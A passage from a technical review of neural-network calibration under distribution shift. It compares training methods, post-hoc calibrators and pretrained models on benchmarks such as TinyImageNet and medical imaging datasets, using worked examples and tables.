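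Dropout's NLL of 5.48 is worse than the ln 200 = 5.30 of a classifier that gives all 200 classes equal probability. Yet the dropout network classified 12.4% of the sketches correctly, about 25 times the rate of random guessing. Its predictions contained useful information, but its confident mistakes raised the NLL by more than that information lowered it. Perfect recalibration would bring the NLL to 5.30 or below, so at least 0.18 of the 5.48 must be calibration error.

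Dropout's ECE of 34.7 points must come mostly from overconfidence. The network's accuracy is 12.4%, so underconfidence can contribute at most 12.4 points, leaving at least 22 from overconfidence.

Adding dropout to AugMix and weak augmentation raised the error on sketches by only one point, but raised the ECE from 25.1% to 39.5% and the NLL from 4.72 to 5.75. Tuning the three methods together lowered the ECE only to 34.6% and the NLL to 5.22.

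### Was the baseline underconfident?

On TinyImageNet, the baseline's ECE fell from 16.4% on clean images to 10.1% on corrupted ones and 8.7% on sketches, even though its error rose from 54% to 90%. By contrast, Minderer and colleagues found that calibration error and classification error tended to rise together in every family of models they examined, and that a simple power law, $\text{ECE} = a \times \text{error}^k$, fitted some families well.

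The most likely explanation is that the baseline was underconfident on clean images. This is an inference, because the paper reports neither mean confidence nor the sign of the gap. But the published numbers allow a rough check. If nearly all of a network's calibration errors have the same sign, its mean confidence is close to either accuracy plus ECE or accuracy minus ECE. That gives these estimates:

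| Network | Accuracy: clean, corrupted, sketches | Estimated mean confidence: clean, corrupted, sketches |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 57.5%, 38.4%, 16.9% | 62%, 54%, 37% |
| Dropout | 56.7%, 30.7%, 12.4% | 67%, 51%, 47% |
| Baseline, if overconfident on clean images | 45.8%, 24.3%, 10.4% | 62%, 34%, 19% |
| Baseline, if underconfident on clean images | 45.8%, 24.3%, 10.4% | 29%, 14–34%, 19% |

For AugMix and dropout, the higher value for clean images is more plausible, because the lower one would mean that confidence rose when the images got worse. On sketches, the baseline's mean confidence is more likely to be 19% than 2%, because predictions flat enough to average 2% would probably have an NLL much closer to 5.30 than to 4.68.

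If the baseline was overconfident on clean images, its confidence fell by 28 points on corrupted images while its accuracy fell by 21. AugMix's confidence fell by 8 points and its accuracy by 19, and dropout's confidence fell by 16 and its accuracy by 26. The baseline's confidence would then have fallen much more than that of the other two, and nothing in plain training explains why. If the baseline was instead underconfident on clean images, its confidence only had to fall from 29% to 19% between photos and sketches. On corrupted images, it could have been underconfident on mild distortions and overconfident on severe ones, so the table gives only a range.

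The label smoothing results are further evidence that the baseline was underconfident. Label smoothing had a clean ECE of 29.5% and an accuracy of 47.5%, which implies a mean confidence of about 18%. That is 11 points below the baseline's mean confidence if the baseline was underconfident, and 44 points below if it was overconfident. The larger drop is implausible because the search never moved more than a quarter of the label away from the true class.

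Label smoothing usually improves the calibration of an ordinary overconfident network. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a 50-layer ResNet on TinyImageNet, and label smoothing cut the ECE on clean images from 5.5% to 3.8%. On CIFAR-100, it cut the ECE from 9.2% to 4.0%.

Weight decay is a possible cause. Ferianc and colleagues' search allowed very strong weight decay, and a network without augmentation needs more of it to avoid overfitting. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well past the best value for accuracy. Because weight decay lowers confidence, enough of it should make a network underconfident.

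Another of Ferianc and colleagues' experiments shows how much the training settings matter. They trained CIFAR-100 networks with the settings they had found for CIFAR-10, including the learning rate and weight decay:

| AugMix on CIFAR-100 | Error: clean, corrupted | ECE: clean, corrupted | NLL: clean, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 settings | 30.1%, 46.1% | 4.4%, 11.4% | 1.17, 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 settings | 30.2%, 45.9% | 8.9%, 8.9% | 1.30, 2.02 |

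The error rates are nearly identical, but with the CIFAR-10 settings the ECE was twice as high on clean images and lower on corrupted ones. The simplest explanation is that these settings lowered confidence on both. They also changed whether AugMix helped calibration on corrupted images. With the CIFAR-10 settings, AugMix lowered the corrupted ECE, which was 10.7% without it, but with the CIFAR-100 settings AugMix raised it from 7.4% to 11.4%.

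If the diagnosis is right, the TinyImageNet baseline was better calibrated than AugMix on corrupted images and sketches because it started out underconfident and its accuracy then fell towards its confidence, not because it judged those images better. This would not make AugMix or dropout well calibrated. The dropout network was badly overconfident on sketches, with a mean confidence near 47% and an accuracy of 12%.

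### What a ranking on clean images predicts

Engineers usually have to choose a method using clean images, so it matters whether the ranking stays the same under shift. Ferianc and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau. For every pair of methods, it checks whether two tests put them in the same order. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. These are the values for TinyImageNet:

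| Measure | Clean and corrupted | Clean and sketches | Corrupted and sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| NLL | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| ECE | 0.12 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

The 17 methods, including combinations and the baseline, form 136 pairs. The two methods in a pair ranked in the same order on clean images and on sketches for 122 pairs by error, 70 by NLL and 41 by ECE.

Choosing the method with the lowest clean error would therefore have worked well for getting a low error on sketches. Clean NLL was a good guide to NLL on corrupted images but no better than chance for sketches. Choosing the lowest clean ECE would have been misleading. The network with the best calibration on clean images, which combined AugMix and weak augmentation after joint tuning, had an ECE of 3.2% on those images and 24.9% on sketches. Label smoothing ranked last on clean images and first on sketches.

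The negative correlation is suggestive but not strong. With 17 unrelated methods, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but some of these methods were related, since four of them combined AugMix with weak augmentation. The correlation also depends on the dataset. On SVHN, where the corruptions added little calibration error, the methods had the same ECE ranking on clean and corrupted images.

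In the same tables, the link between accuracy and calibration weakens under distribution shift. Ranking the 17 methods by error and by ECE gives a tau of 0.65 on clean TinyImageNet images, −0.15 on corrupted ones and −0.28 on sketches. More accurate networks were usually better calibrated on clean images but more often worse calibrated on sketches, although many of the sketch error rates were too close together for their order to mean much.

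*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found something similar for pretrained models that classify satellite images. The models' rankings by accuracy and by ECE agreed moderately in most conditions, with a tau of about 0.4 to 0.6, but tau fell to about zero under severe image noise.

### Confidence that grows after the error stops falling

According to Guo and colleagues, training keeps raising a network's confidence after the network has learned to classify its training images correctly. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) adds that this tends to enlarge the weights, and with them the logits.

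Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, explain why this can improve calibration on training images and damage it on test images. They use the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit:

$$m = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$$

The margin is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. Each other class has at most $e^{-m}$ times the probability of the true class, so with $K$ classes the probability left for the others satisfies

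$$1 - p_y \;\leq\; (K-1)\,e^{-m}$$

For a correct prediction, $1-p_y$ is the distance between the confidence and 100%. For a wrong prediction, the confidence itself is at most $1-p_y$, because the predicted class is one of the others. Averaging over all images gives

$$\text{ECE} \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}[1-p_y] \;\leq\; (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-m}\bigr]$$

(Their theorem uses the smallest margin that a slight change to the image could produce, which makes the bound looser.)

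Suppose a ten-class network has a margin of 5 on every training image, which bounds its training ECE at 0.06. Doubling all the logits doubles the margins and lowers the bound to 0.0004. Suppose the network also misclassifies a test image with a margin of −2, and nearly all the probability is split between the wrong class and the true one. Doubling the logits raises its confidence in the wrong class from 88% to 98%. The error rate doesn't change on the training or test images, but calibration improves only on the training images.

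In experiments with small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, the Muon optimiser produced unusually large margins on the training images. Training ECE dropped almost to zero, but test ECE stayed high.

Xie and colleagues tracked a 50-layer ResNet over 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. ECE was lowest at epoch 60. By epoch 200, accuracy and ECE had both risen. Almost no low-confidence predictions remained, because the network had become nearly as confident on the images it had been unsure about at epoch 60 as on the rest. A vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and a language model on exam questions showed the same pattern during fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues propose keeping a copy of the early network and penalising the final one when its probabilities differ from the copy's.

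*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes part of the problem to when engineers stop training. They usually stop training a large language model before its test loss rises, but they often train an image classifier past that point because they care about its error rate. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows theoretically that, for a simple linear classifier with more parameters than data points, stopping early gives better calibration than training indefinitely.

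This mechanism explains how accuracy can improve while calibration worsens within a single training run, but it explains less about the TinyImageNet results. Those networks all trained for 200 epochs with the same learning rate and weight decay. Dropout makes the training images harder to fit, so it should have limited the growth of confidence, yet the dropout network was far more confident on sketches than the baseline. A strongly regularised baseline may never have reached the stage at which confidence becomes excessive.

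### The calibration generalisation gap

A related explanation starts from the difference between training and test images. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the test ECE into two parts:

$$\text{test ECE} \;\leq\; \text{training ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}|$$

They call the last term the calibration generalisation gap. The inequality itself is always true, but they add two empirical claims. The training ECE of networks trained on NLL is usually close to zero, even when they still make many mistakes on the training images. And the calibration gap is usually no larger than the gap between test error and training error. Together these give

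$$\text{test ECE} \;\lesssim\; |\text{test error} - \text{training error}|$$

To test this, they used CIFAR-5m, about six million artificial images generated to resemble CIFAR-10. In the main experiments, networks distinguished only cars from trucks. The researchers trained a small vision transformer on 10,000 of the images, without augmentation. Early on, the training and test ECE were both below 5%, although the test error was above 20%. From about batch 600, the test error kept falling while the test ECE rose. By the end, the network had fitted its training images and made most of its predictions with confidence above 90%. Its test ECE was close to its test error, which is the highest ECE that overconfidence alone can produce.

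Training on a million images, with new ones in every epoch, prevented the network from memorising them. The test ECE then stayed at or below 5% across a wide range of test errors. It also stayed within this limit for several other architectures, including ResNets and DenseNets, and in a ten-class version of the experiment.

Carrell and colleagues conclude that anything that narrows the error gap, such as more data or heavy augmentation, also tends to improve calibration. This seems to hold on clean TinyImageNet images, where weak augmentation, AugMix and dropout all lowered both the error and the ECE. But their argument is about reducing overconfidence, and if the baseline was underconfident, these methods would have lowered the ECE by raising its confidence. The baseline would then probably have been underconfident on its training images too, so their claim about the training ECE would not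 hold for it. They present neither claim as universal, and their own networks used little or no weight decay.

On shifted images, the prediction fails. The paper doesn't report training error for the TinyImageNet networks, but if it was near zero for all of them, the upper limit on ECE for corrupted images would be 75.7% for the baseline and 61.6% for AugMix. The actual ECE was far below both limits, so it could rise from 10.1% with the baseline to 15.8% with AugMix even though the limit fell. Carrell and colleagues tested only images from the same source as the training data, so this result doesn't contradict their measurements, but it limits how far their conclusion extends.

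### Expertise and confidence

Berta and colleagues provide a model that can reproduce the whole TinyImageNet pattern. As in Zhang and colleagues' model of mixup, the images of two classes form Gaussian clouds. The linear classifier that separates them has two important properties. Its expertise level $a$ measures how well its weights point in the direction that separates the classes. Its confidence level $c$ is the length of the weight vector, which sets the size of the logits. The error rate depends only on expertise:

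$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{a}{2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The refinement term of the NLL also depends only on $a$. The classifier is calibrated when $c = a$, overconfident when $c > a$ and underconfident when $c < a$. If $c$ is twice $a$, all the logits are twice as large as they should be.

Training does not force a classifier's expertise and confidence levels to match. Suppose both start at 2, so the classifier is calibrated. A change that raises expertise to 3 cuts the error from 15.9% to 6.7%, but if it also raises the confidence level to 6, the classifier becomes very overconfident.

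The model extends easily to a shift that moves the two classes closer together. Halving the distance between them halves the expertise of any linear classifier but leaves its weights, and therefore its confidence level, unchanged. Take a cautious classifier with an expertise of 2 and a confidence level of 1, and a better one with 3 for both:

| Classifier | Error, clean | Error, shifted | $c/a$, clean | $c/a$, shifted |
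|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 15.9% | 30.9% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Better | 6.7% | 22.7% | 1 | 2 |

The better classifier makes fewer mistakes on both clean and shifted images. It is perfectly calibrated on the clean images but overconfident on the shifted ones, where the cautious classifier happens to be perfectly calibrated. The calibration ranking reverses while the error ranking stays the same, much as happened between clean TinyImageNet images and sketches.

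Berta and colleagues also used the model to study regularisation. They found that the strength that minimises calibration error generally differs from the one that minimises refinement error, so tuning on NLL leads to a compromise. In the version of the model they consider most like computer vision, calibration is best under stronger regularisation than refinement is, so the compromise should be slightly overconfident. This makes the underconfident-baseline diagnosis harder to accept. Other versions reverse the order, and Ferianc and colleagues' limited search may have missed the lowest NLL anyway, but an underconfident baseline would still be unusual.

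Ferianc and colleagues studied the mismatch between error and calibration by moving the weights of a trained CIFAR-10 network in a straight line back to their starting values and measuring both along the way. The error and calibration curves had different shapes. In two-dimensional maps of the weights, the region of low error was wider than the region of low ECE or NLL, and the two were not aligned. AugMix and dropout made error, but not ECE, change more smoothly along the line.

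Berta and colleagues advise training for refinement and calibrating afterwards. Their method keeps the network from the epoch with the lowest held-out NLL after temperature scaling, and applies the temperature fitted at that epoch. On clean CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN images, this gave a lower NLL than stopping at the lowest ordinary loss and only then fitting a temperature.

In the two-classifier example, fitting a temperature on clean images would give 0.5 for the cautious classifier, doubling its logits and calibrating it on those images. After the shift, it would be exactly as overconfident, relative to its expertise, as the better classifier. The same procedure could test whether the TinyImageNet baseline was underconfident on clean photos. If it was, its fitted temperature would be below 1, and applying it would raise the ECE on sketches above 8.7%.

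## Real-world shifts, pretrained models and calibration after training

A training method that changes only a classifier's confidence is much less useful if an engineer can correct that confidence after training. A method that also prevents mistakes remains useful, because temperature scaling, one such correction, does not change any predicted class. How much the training method matters therefore depends on how well these corrections work on images from new places and new equipment, and on how the pretrained networks that engineers now often start from behave on those images.

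Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts:

| Images | Classes | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 (living things) | 17 | New subgroups of the same classes |
| Entity30 (broad categories) | 30 | New subgroups of the same classes |
| Wildlife photos | 182 | New camera locations |
| DomainNet (photos of objects) | 345 | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings, sketches |
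| Tissue slides | 2 | Hospitals that stain the tissue differently |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Other scanners and patients |
| Retina photos | 5 | Other countries and cameras |
| Mammograms | 4 | Other scanners |

They combined five training losses with ten calibrators (methods that correct the probabilities after training) and measured ECE and the Brier score. They did not compare augmentation methods or dropout, so their results give only indirect evidence about those.

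### Losses that lower confidence

The five losses were the usual NLL, label smoothing, focal loss (which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently), entropy regularisation, and a combination of label smoothing and entropy regularisation. Entropy regularisation rewards the network for spreading out its probabilities:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p_y - \alpha H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

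The entropy $H$ is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Roschewitz and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ and label smoothing of 0.05.

Suppose a ten-class network can give a training image whatever probabilities minimise the loss. With entropy regularisation alone, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 99.96%, so this regularisation hardly limits confidence on easy images. The loss is lowest at 95.5% with label smoothing alone, and at 92% with both.

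Before any correction, the combination had the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score in six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither of the combined methods was as consistent when used alone.

After correction, no loss consistently beat ordinary training. A likely reason is that all five losses gave about the same balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes). They differed mainly in confidence, which the calibrator resets. This reasoning doesn't apply to AugMix, because it also prevented many mistakes on corrupted images. Training-only dropout prevented fewer mistakes and often increased overconfidence, so its value depends on whether a calibrator can remove the extra confidence under shift.

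### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

A temperature fitted on clean images is often too low for shifted ones. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a crude remedy in which they added photos of textures to the images used to fit the calibrator and labelled each photo with equal probability for every class. They used the same textures, which were unrelated to the task, for both animal images and mammograms. Adding about one texture photo for every ten ordinary images worked well.

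The ten-class network from the section on dropout had 98% confidence and 95% accuracy on clean images, but 90% confidence and 60% accuracy on blurred ones. Suppose its confidence on textures is also 90%.

| Images used to fit the temperature | $T$ | Clean: confidence (accuracy 95%) | Blurred: confidence (accuracy 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 1.18 | 95% | 82% |
| Clean, plus 10% textures | 1.37 | 90% | 73% |

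The textures cut the overconfidence on blurred images from 22 points to 13, but the network is now 5 points underconfident on clean ones.

The experiments showed the same pattern. For single models, calibrators fitted with textures gave the best ECE and Brier scores on shifted images, whichever loss the model was trained with, but on several tasks they raised the ECE on ordinary test images. The gain came from the textures rather than from a more elaborate calibrator, since temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based scaling. Energy-based scaling is a newer method that gives each image its own temperature and also uses unrelated images.

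For ensembles of three models, however, textures often worsened calibration on both shifted and ordinary images, probably because confidence was corrected twice, as happens when mixup is combined with ensembles. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each model and then averaging their predictions worked best under shift.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that scaling after averaging gave better calibration on ordinary images in most tasks, which fits Rahaman and Thiery's advice to average first. Scaling first leaves the ensemble less confident, which hurts calibration on ordinary images but helps once accuracy has dropped.

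### Fitting the calibrator on noisy images

Augmentation can also help after training. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, fitted calibrators on images with added Gaussian noise:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on clean held-out images.
2. Find ten noise strengths at which accuracy falls in equal steps from that value to random guessing. For a ten-class network with 91% accuracy, the steps are 91%, 82%, 73% and so on down to 10%.
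3. Make a noisy copy of the held-out images at each strength, and keep the labels.
4. Fit the calibrator on all the copies together.

They tested this on rotated, shifted, sheared and zoomed CIFAR-10 images and on the ImageNet corruptions. Besides temperature scaling, they used isotonic regression, which replaces the probabilities using a step function that never decreases. These are some of the ECEs:

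| Network | No correction | Temperature: clean, noisy | Isotonic: clean, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.158, 0.053 | 0.176, 0.049 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 0.206 | 0.151, 0.135 | 0.168, 0.088 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.130 | 0.049, 0.050 | 0.142, 0.037 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.045, 0.093 | 0.122, 0.029 |
| EfficientNetB7, ImageNet | 0.092 | 0.135, 0.074 | 0.132, 0.049 |

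Noise improved isotonic regression in every row and temperature scaling in three rows. With temperature scaling, it made no difference for the ImageNet ResNet50 and doubled the ECE of the ImageNet VGG19. The approach also lowered ECE on ObjectNet, a set of real photos with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

Tomani and colleagues pooled all ten strengths of a distortion before computing its ECE. Underconfidence on mild distortions can then cancel overconfidence on severe ones, so the table probably makes scaling with a single temperature look better than it is. On clean ImageNet images, predictions scaled with a temperature fitted on noisy images were about as badly calibrated as uncorrected ones. Isotonic regression kept its calibration on clean images, perhaps because it can lower some confidences more than others.

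Isotonic regression does less well when measured by NLL than by ECE. For the ImageNet VGG19, fitting it on noisy images halved the ECE compared with no correction but raised the NLL from 2.94 to 3.15. The Brier score improved slightly, from 0.688 to 0.681. The NLL probably rose because isotonic regression can push some probabilities to nearly zero.

The method should fail when most of the images in use are clean. In the example with 91% accuracy, the network is right on only about half of the noisy images, so a calibrator fitted to them will set confidence far too low on clean images. The method should also fail when a real shift changes the relationship between confidence and accuracy differently from noise. Suppose that, at 70% confidence, the network is right on half of the noisy images but only a quarter of the sketches. The calibrator will lower the 70% to 50%, which is still 25 points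 too high for the sketches.

### Averaging over altered copies of a test image

Test-time augmentation doesn't require guessing how common each degree of shift will be. In *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023) made four altered copies of each test image with small flips, rotations, zooms, warps and brightness changes. They averaged the logits of the original and its four copies, then applied a calibrator fitted on ordinary, unaltered images.

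Suppose a network must classify a skin photo as melanoma or a harmless mole. The melanoma logit is 3 points above the mole logit on the original photo, and 2, 1, 0 and −1 points above it on four altered copies. The average lead is 1 point, so averaging lowers the confidence in melanoma from 95% to 73%. If the lead were 3 points on all five images, the confidence would stay at 95%.

Across nine architectures, this averaging lowered the ECE and Brier score on corrupted CIFAR images. It also raised accuracy on ordinary images. With temperature scaling on ordinary skin photos, it raised accuracy from 85.1% to 86.9% and lowered the NLL from 0.343 to 0.317, but raised the ECE from 2.7% to 3.3%. The temperature was fitted to logits that had not been averaged, so the averaged predictions may have been slightly underconfident, like those of an ensemble of calibrated networks.

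One study tested a ResNet34, trained on photos from Barcelona, Vienna and Queensland, on 830 photos from a New York hospital. A doctor would review every case in which the model's confidence fell below a threshold.

| Method | Above 80% confidence: photos, accuracy | Above 95% confidence: photos, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 760, 72.6% | 666, 74.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 540, 75.2% | 130, 83.8% |
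| Temperature scaling + averaging | 540, 78.7% | 119, 85.7% |

At the 80% threshold, averaging made the accepted predictions more accurate without sending any more cases to the doctor. But even with both corrections, the network was still overconfident on the cases where a doctor would trust it most. Its predictions above 95% confidence were right only 86% of the time.

Averaging can lower confidence only if the copies get different predictions. Flipping or rotating a picture doesn't remove thick fog, so a network may make the same confident mistake on all five copies. A network trained with AugMix's consistency loss may also benefit less from averaging, though Hekler, Brinker and Buettner didn't test that combination.

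### Are pretrained models overconfident or underconfident?

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models from 16 families. The calibration of vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, another design without convolutions, worsened more slowly under corruption than that of older networks. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated under strong shift. Families that did well on ImageNet also tended to do well on shifted images, which was not true of the training methods that Ferianc and colleagues compared on TinyImageNet.

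More pretraining data did not explain the differences in calibration. When Minderer and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, its ECE on ImageNet after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Roschewitz and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from foundation models (networks pretrained on very large collections for many uses) were clearly better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever calibrator they used. They also ruled out model size as the reason. The two results are compatible because the first study compared different amounts of pretraining and tested on clean images, while the second compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch and tested on shifted images.

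Minderer and colleagues also asked whether small differences in calibration matter. They compared the total cost of wrong predictions and of cases passed to a person for two networks, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had the lower total cost unless people handled more than about 70% of the cases.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer pretrained networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photos. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, so its mean confidence was about 77%. An older vision transformer was less accurate (81.8%) but better calibrated (ECE 0.038).

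As corruption got stronger, ECE fell for the newer networks and rose for the older ones. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photos, it fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The newer networks' confidence had been too low, so their ECE fell as their accuracy dropped towards it. The same probably happened with the TinyImageNet baseline.

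Temperature scaling removes this advantage. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary photos from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at corruption strength 4 and by 0.034 at strength 5.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner did not determine why the networks were underconfident. They list augmentation and regularisation among the possible causes, and the mixup experiments show that soft labels can make networks underconfident. If augmentation or regularisation is the cause, the calibration of a pretrained model still depends on its training recipe, which someone other than the user chose. Fine-tuning can also undo the recipe's effect. After the researchers fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin photos, ECE rose with the error rate under corruption, as in older networks.

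*Beyond Accuracy*, which reports the newest results on satellite images, tested 16 image encoders, nearly all pretrained. It kept their weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. Simulated cloud of medium strength reduced mean accuracy from 84% to 34% and made almost every model overconfident. On two datasets of ordinary colour images, the ECE rose from about 0.02 to 0.44 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and to 0.25 for those pretrained on ImageNet.

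Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles of five linear classifiers compensated for this. A Gaussian-process classifier, a Bayesian alternative to the linear one, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

These models were already well calibrated on clean images, so they had no underconfidence to offset the drop in accuracy. Knowing that a model is a foundation model is therefore not enough to predict whether it will be overconfident or underconfident. The direction of the error also depends on how the model's outputs are converted into probabilities. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes foundation models such as CLIP, which compare an image with text, as underconfident when they use raw similarity scores, because the resulting probabilities are nearly uniform. It corrects this by fitting a temperature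 on unlabelled test images so that the probabilities resemble those of an ordinary classifier. If that classifier is overconfident under the shift, the correction will probably copy some of its overconfidence.

### Expectation Consistency Loss

Unlabelled images from the new source are often easy to get, and Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, use them during training. They start by asking exactly when calibration survives a covariate shift. For the predicted class, the condition is that at every confidence level $c$,

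$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[P(\hat Y = Y \mid X)\,\big|\,\hat P = c\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[P(\hat Y = Y \mid X)\,\big|\,\hat P = c\bigr]$$

Images that get a confidence of 80% must have the same average chance of being classified correctly in the old and new data, even if the images themselves look completely different.

Suppose a network gives 80% confidence to all photos, but gets 90% of sharp ones and 60% of hazy ones right. If two thirds of the photos in the old data are sharp, its overall accuracy is 80% and it is calibrated. If only one third are sharp in the new data, its accuracy falls to 70% and it is overconfident. If it had given 90% confidence to sharp photos and 60% to hazy ones, it would have stayed calibrated when the mix changed.

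The method adds a second output layer that estimates the chance of each class for each image. It groups old and new images by confidence and penalises the network when the average estimates in a group differ between the two sources. Dong and colleagues tested it on three collections of digits, training with labels from two and testing on the third:

| Test digits and network | ECE, no correction | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, new loss | ECE, with labels from the test source |
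|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 27.3% | 27.7% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 61.9% | 61.3% | 21.5% | 1.0% |
| SVHN, ResNet20 | 68.2% | 68.1% | 36.8% | 0.5% |

The improvement over temperature scaling is large, though an older method based on distributionally robust learning came close on SVHN, with 23.7% and 40.1%. An ECE of 37% is still far too high for practical use.

A weakness in the design may explain part of the remaining calibration error. The second output layer learns from labelled old images, so its estimates on the new images can be wrong for the same reasons as the classifier's. The theory also covers only covariate shift.

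If the approach works on larger problems, engineers would use unlabelled images from a particular hospital or camera to calibrate a network for it during training. Comparisons of training methods would then have to include this step, because a method's ECE without it would poorly predict its ECE in use.

### When people disagree about the label

All these methods treat the label as certain. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) questions this using CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human answers for each CIFAR-10 test image. If 36 people see a cat and 15 see a dog, the standard label is 100% cat, while the human label is 71% cat and 29% dog. A classifier that predicts 95% cat and 5% dog has a Brier score of 0.005 against the standard label but 0.12 against the human label.

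Dogah trained three sizes of ResNet and fitted one temperature on standard labels and another on human labels. The temperature for human labels was 1.26 to 1.32 times as high, so ordinary calibration left the networks more confident than people were. But the Brier score differed by only 0.002 to 0.003, compared with an average of 0.079 for language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which people disagree more.

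Dogah fitted the first temperature to minimise NLL and the second to minimise the Brier score, which he also used to compare them, so some difference was almost certain. The usual labels therefore seem good enough for fitting a temperature on clear photos.

This could be different for shifted images, because the corruption benchmarks keep the original label even when the distortion ruins the image. A classifier that gives cat and dog similar probabilities for a badly blurred animal may match most people's judgments and still get a poor NLL. CIFAR-10H has human labels only for the clean test images. Human labels for the corrupted images would show how much of the loss at high corruption strengths comes from images that people can't identify either.
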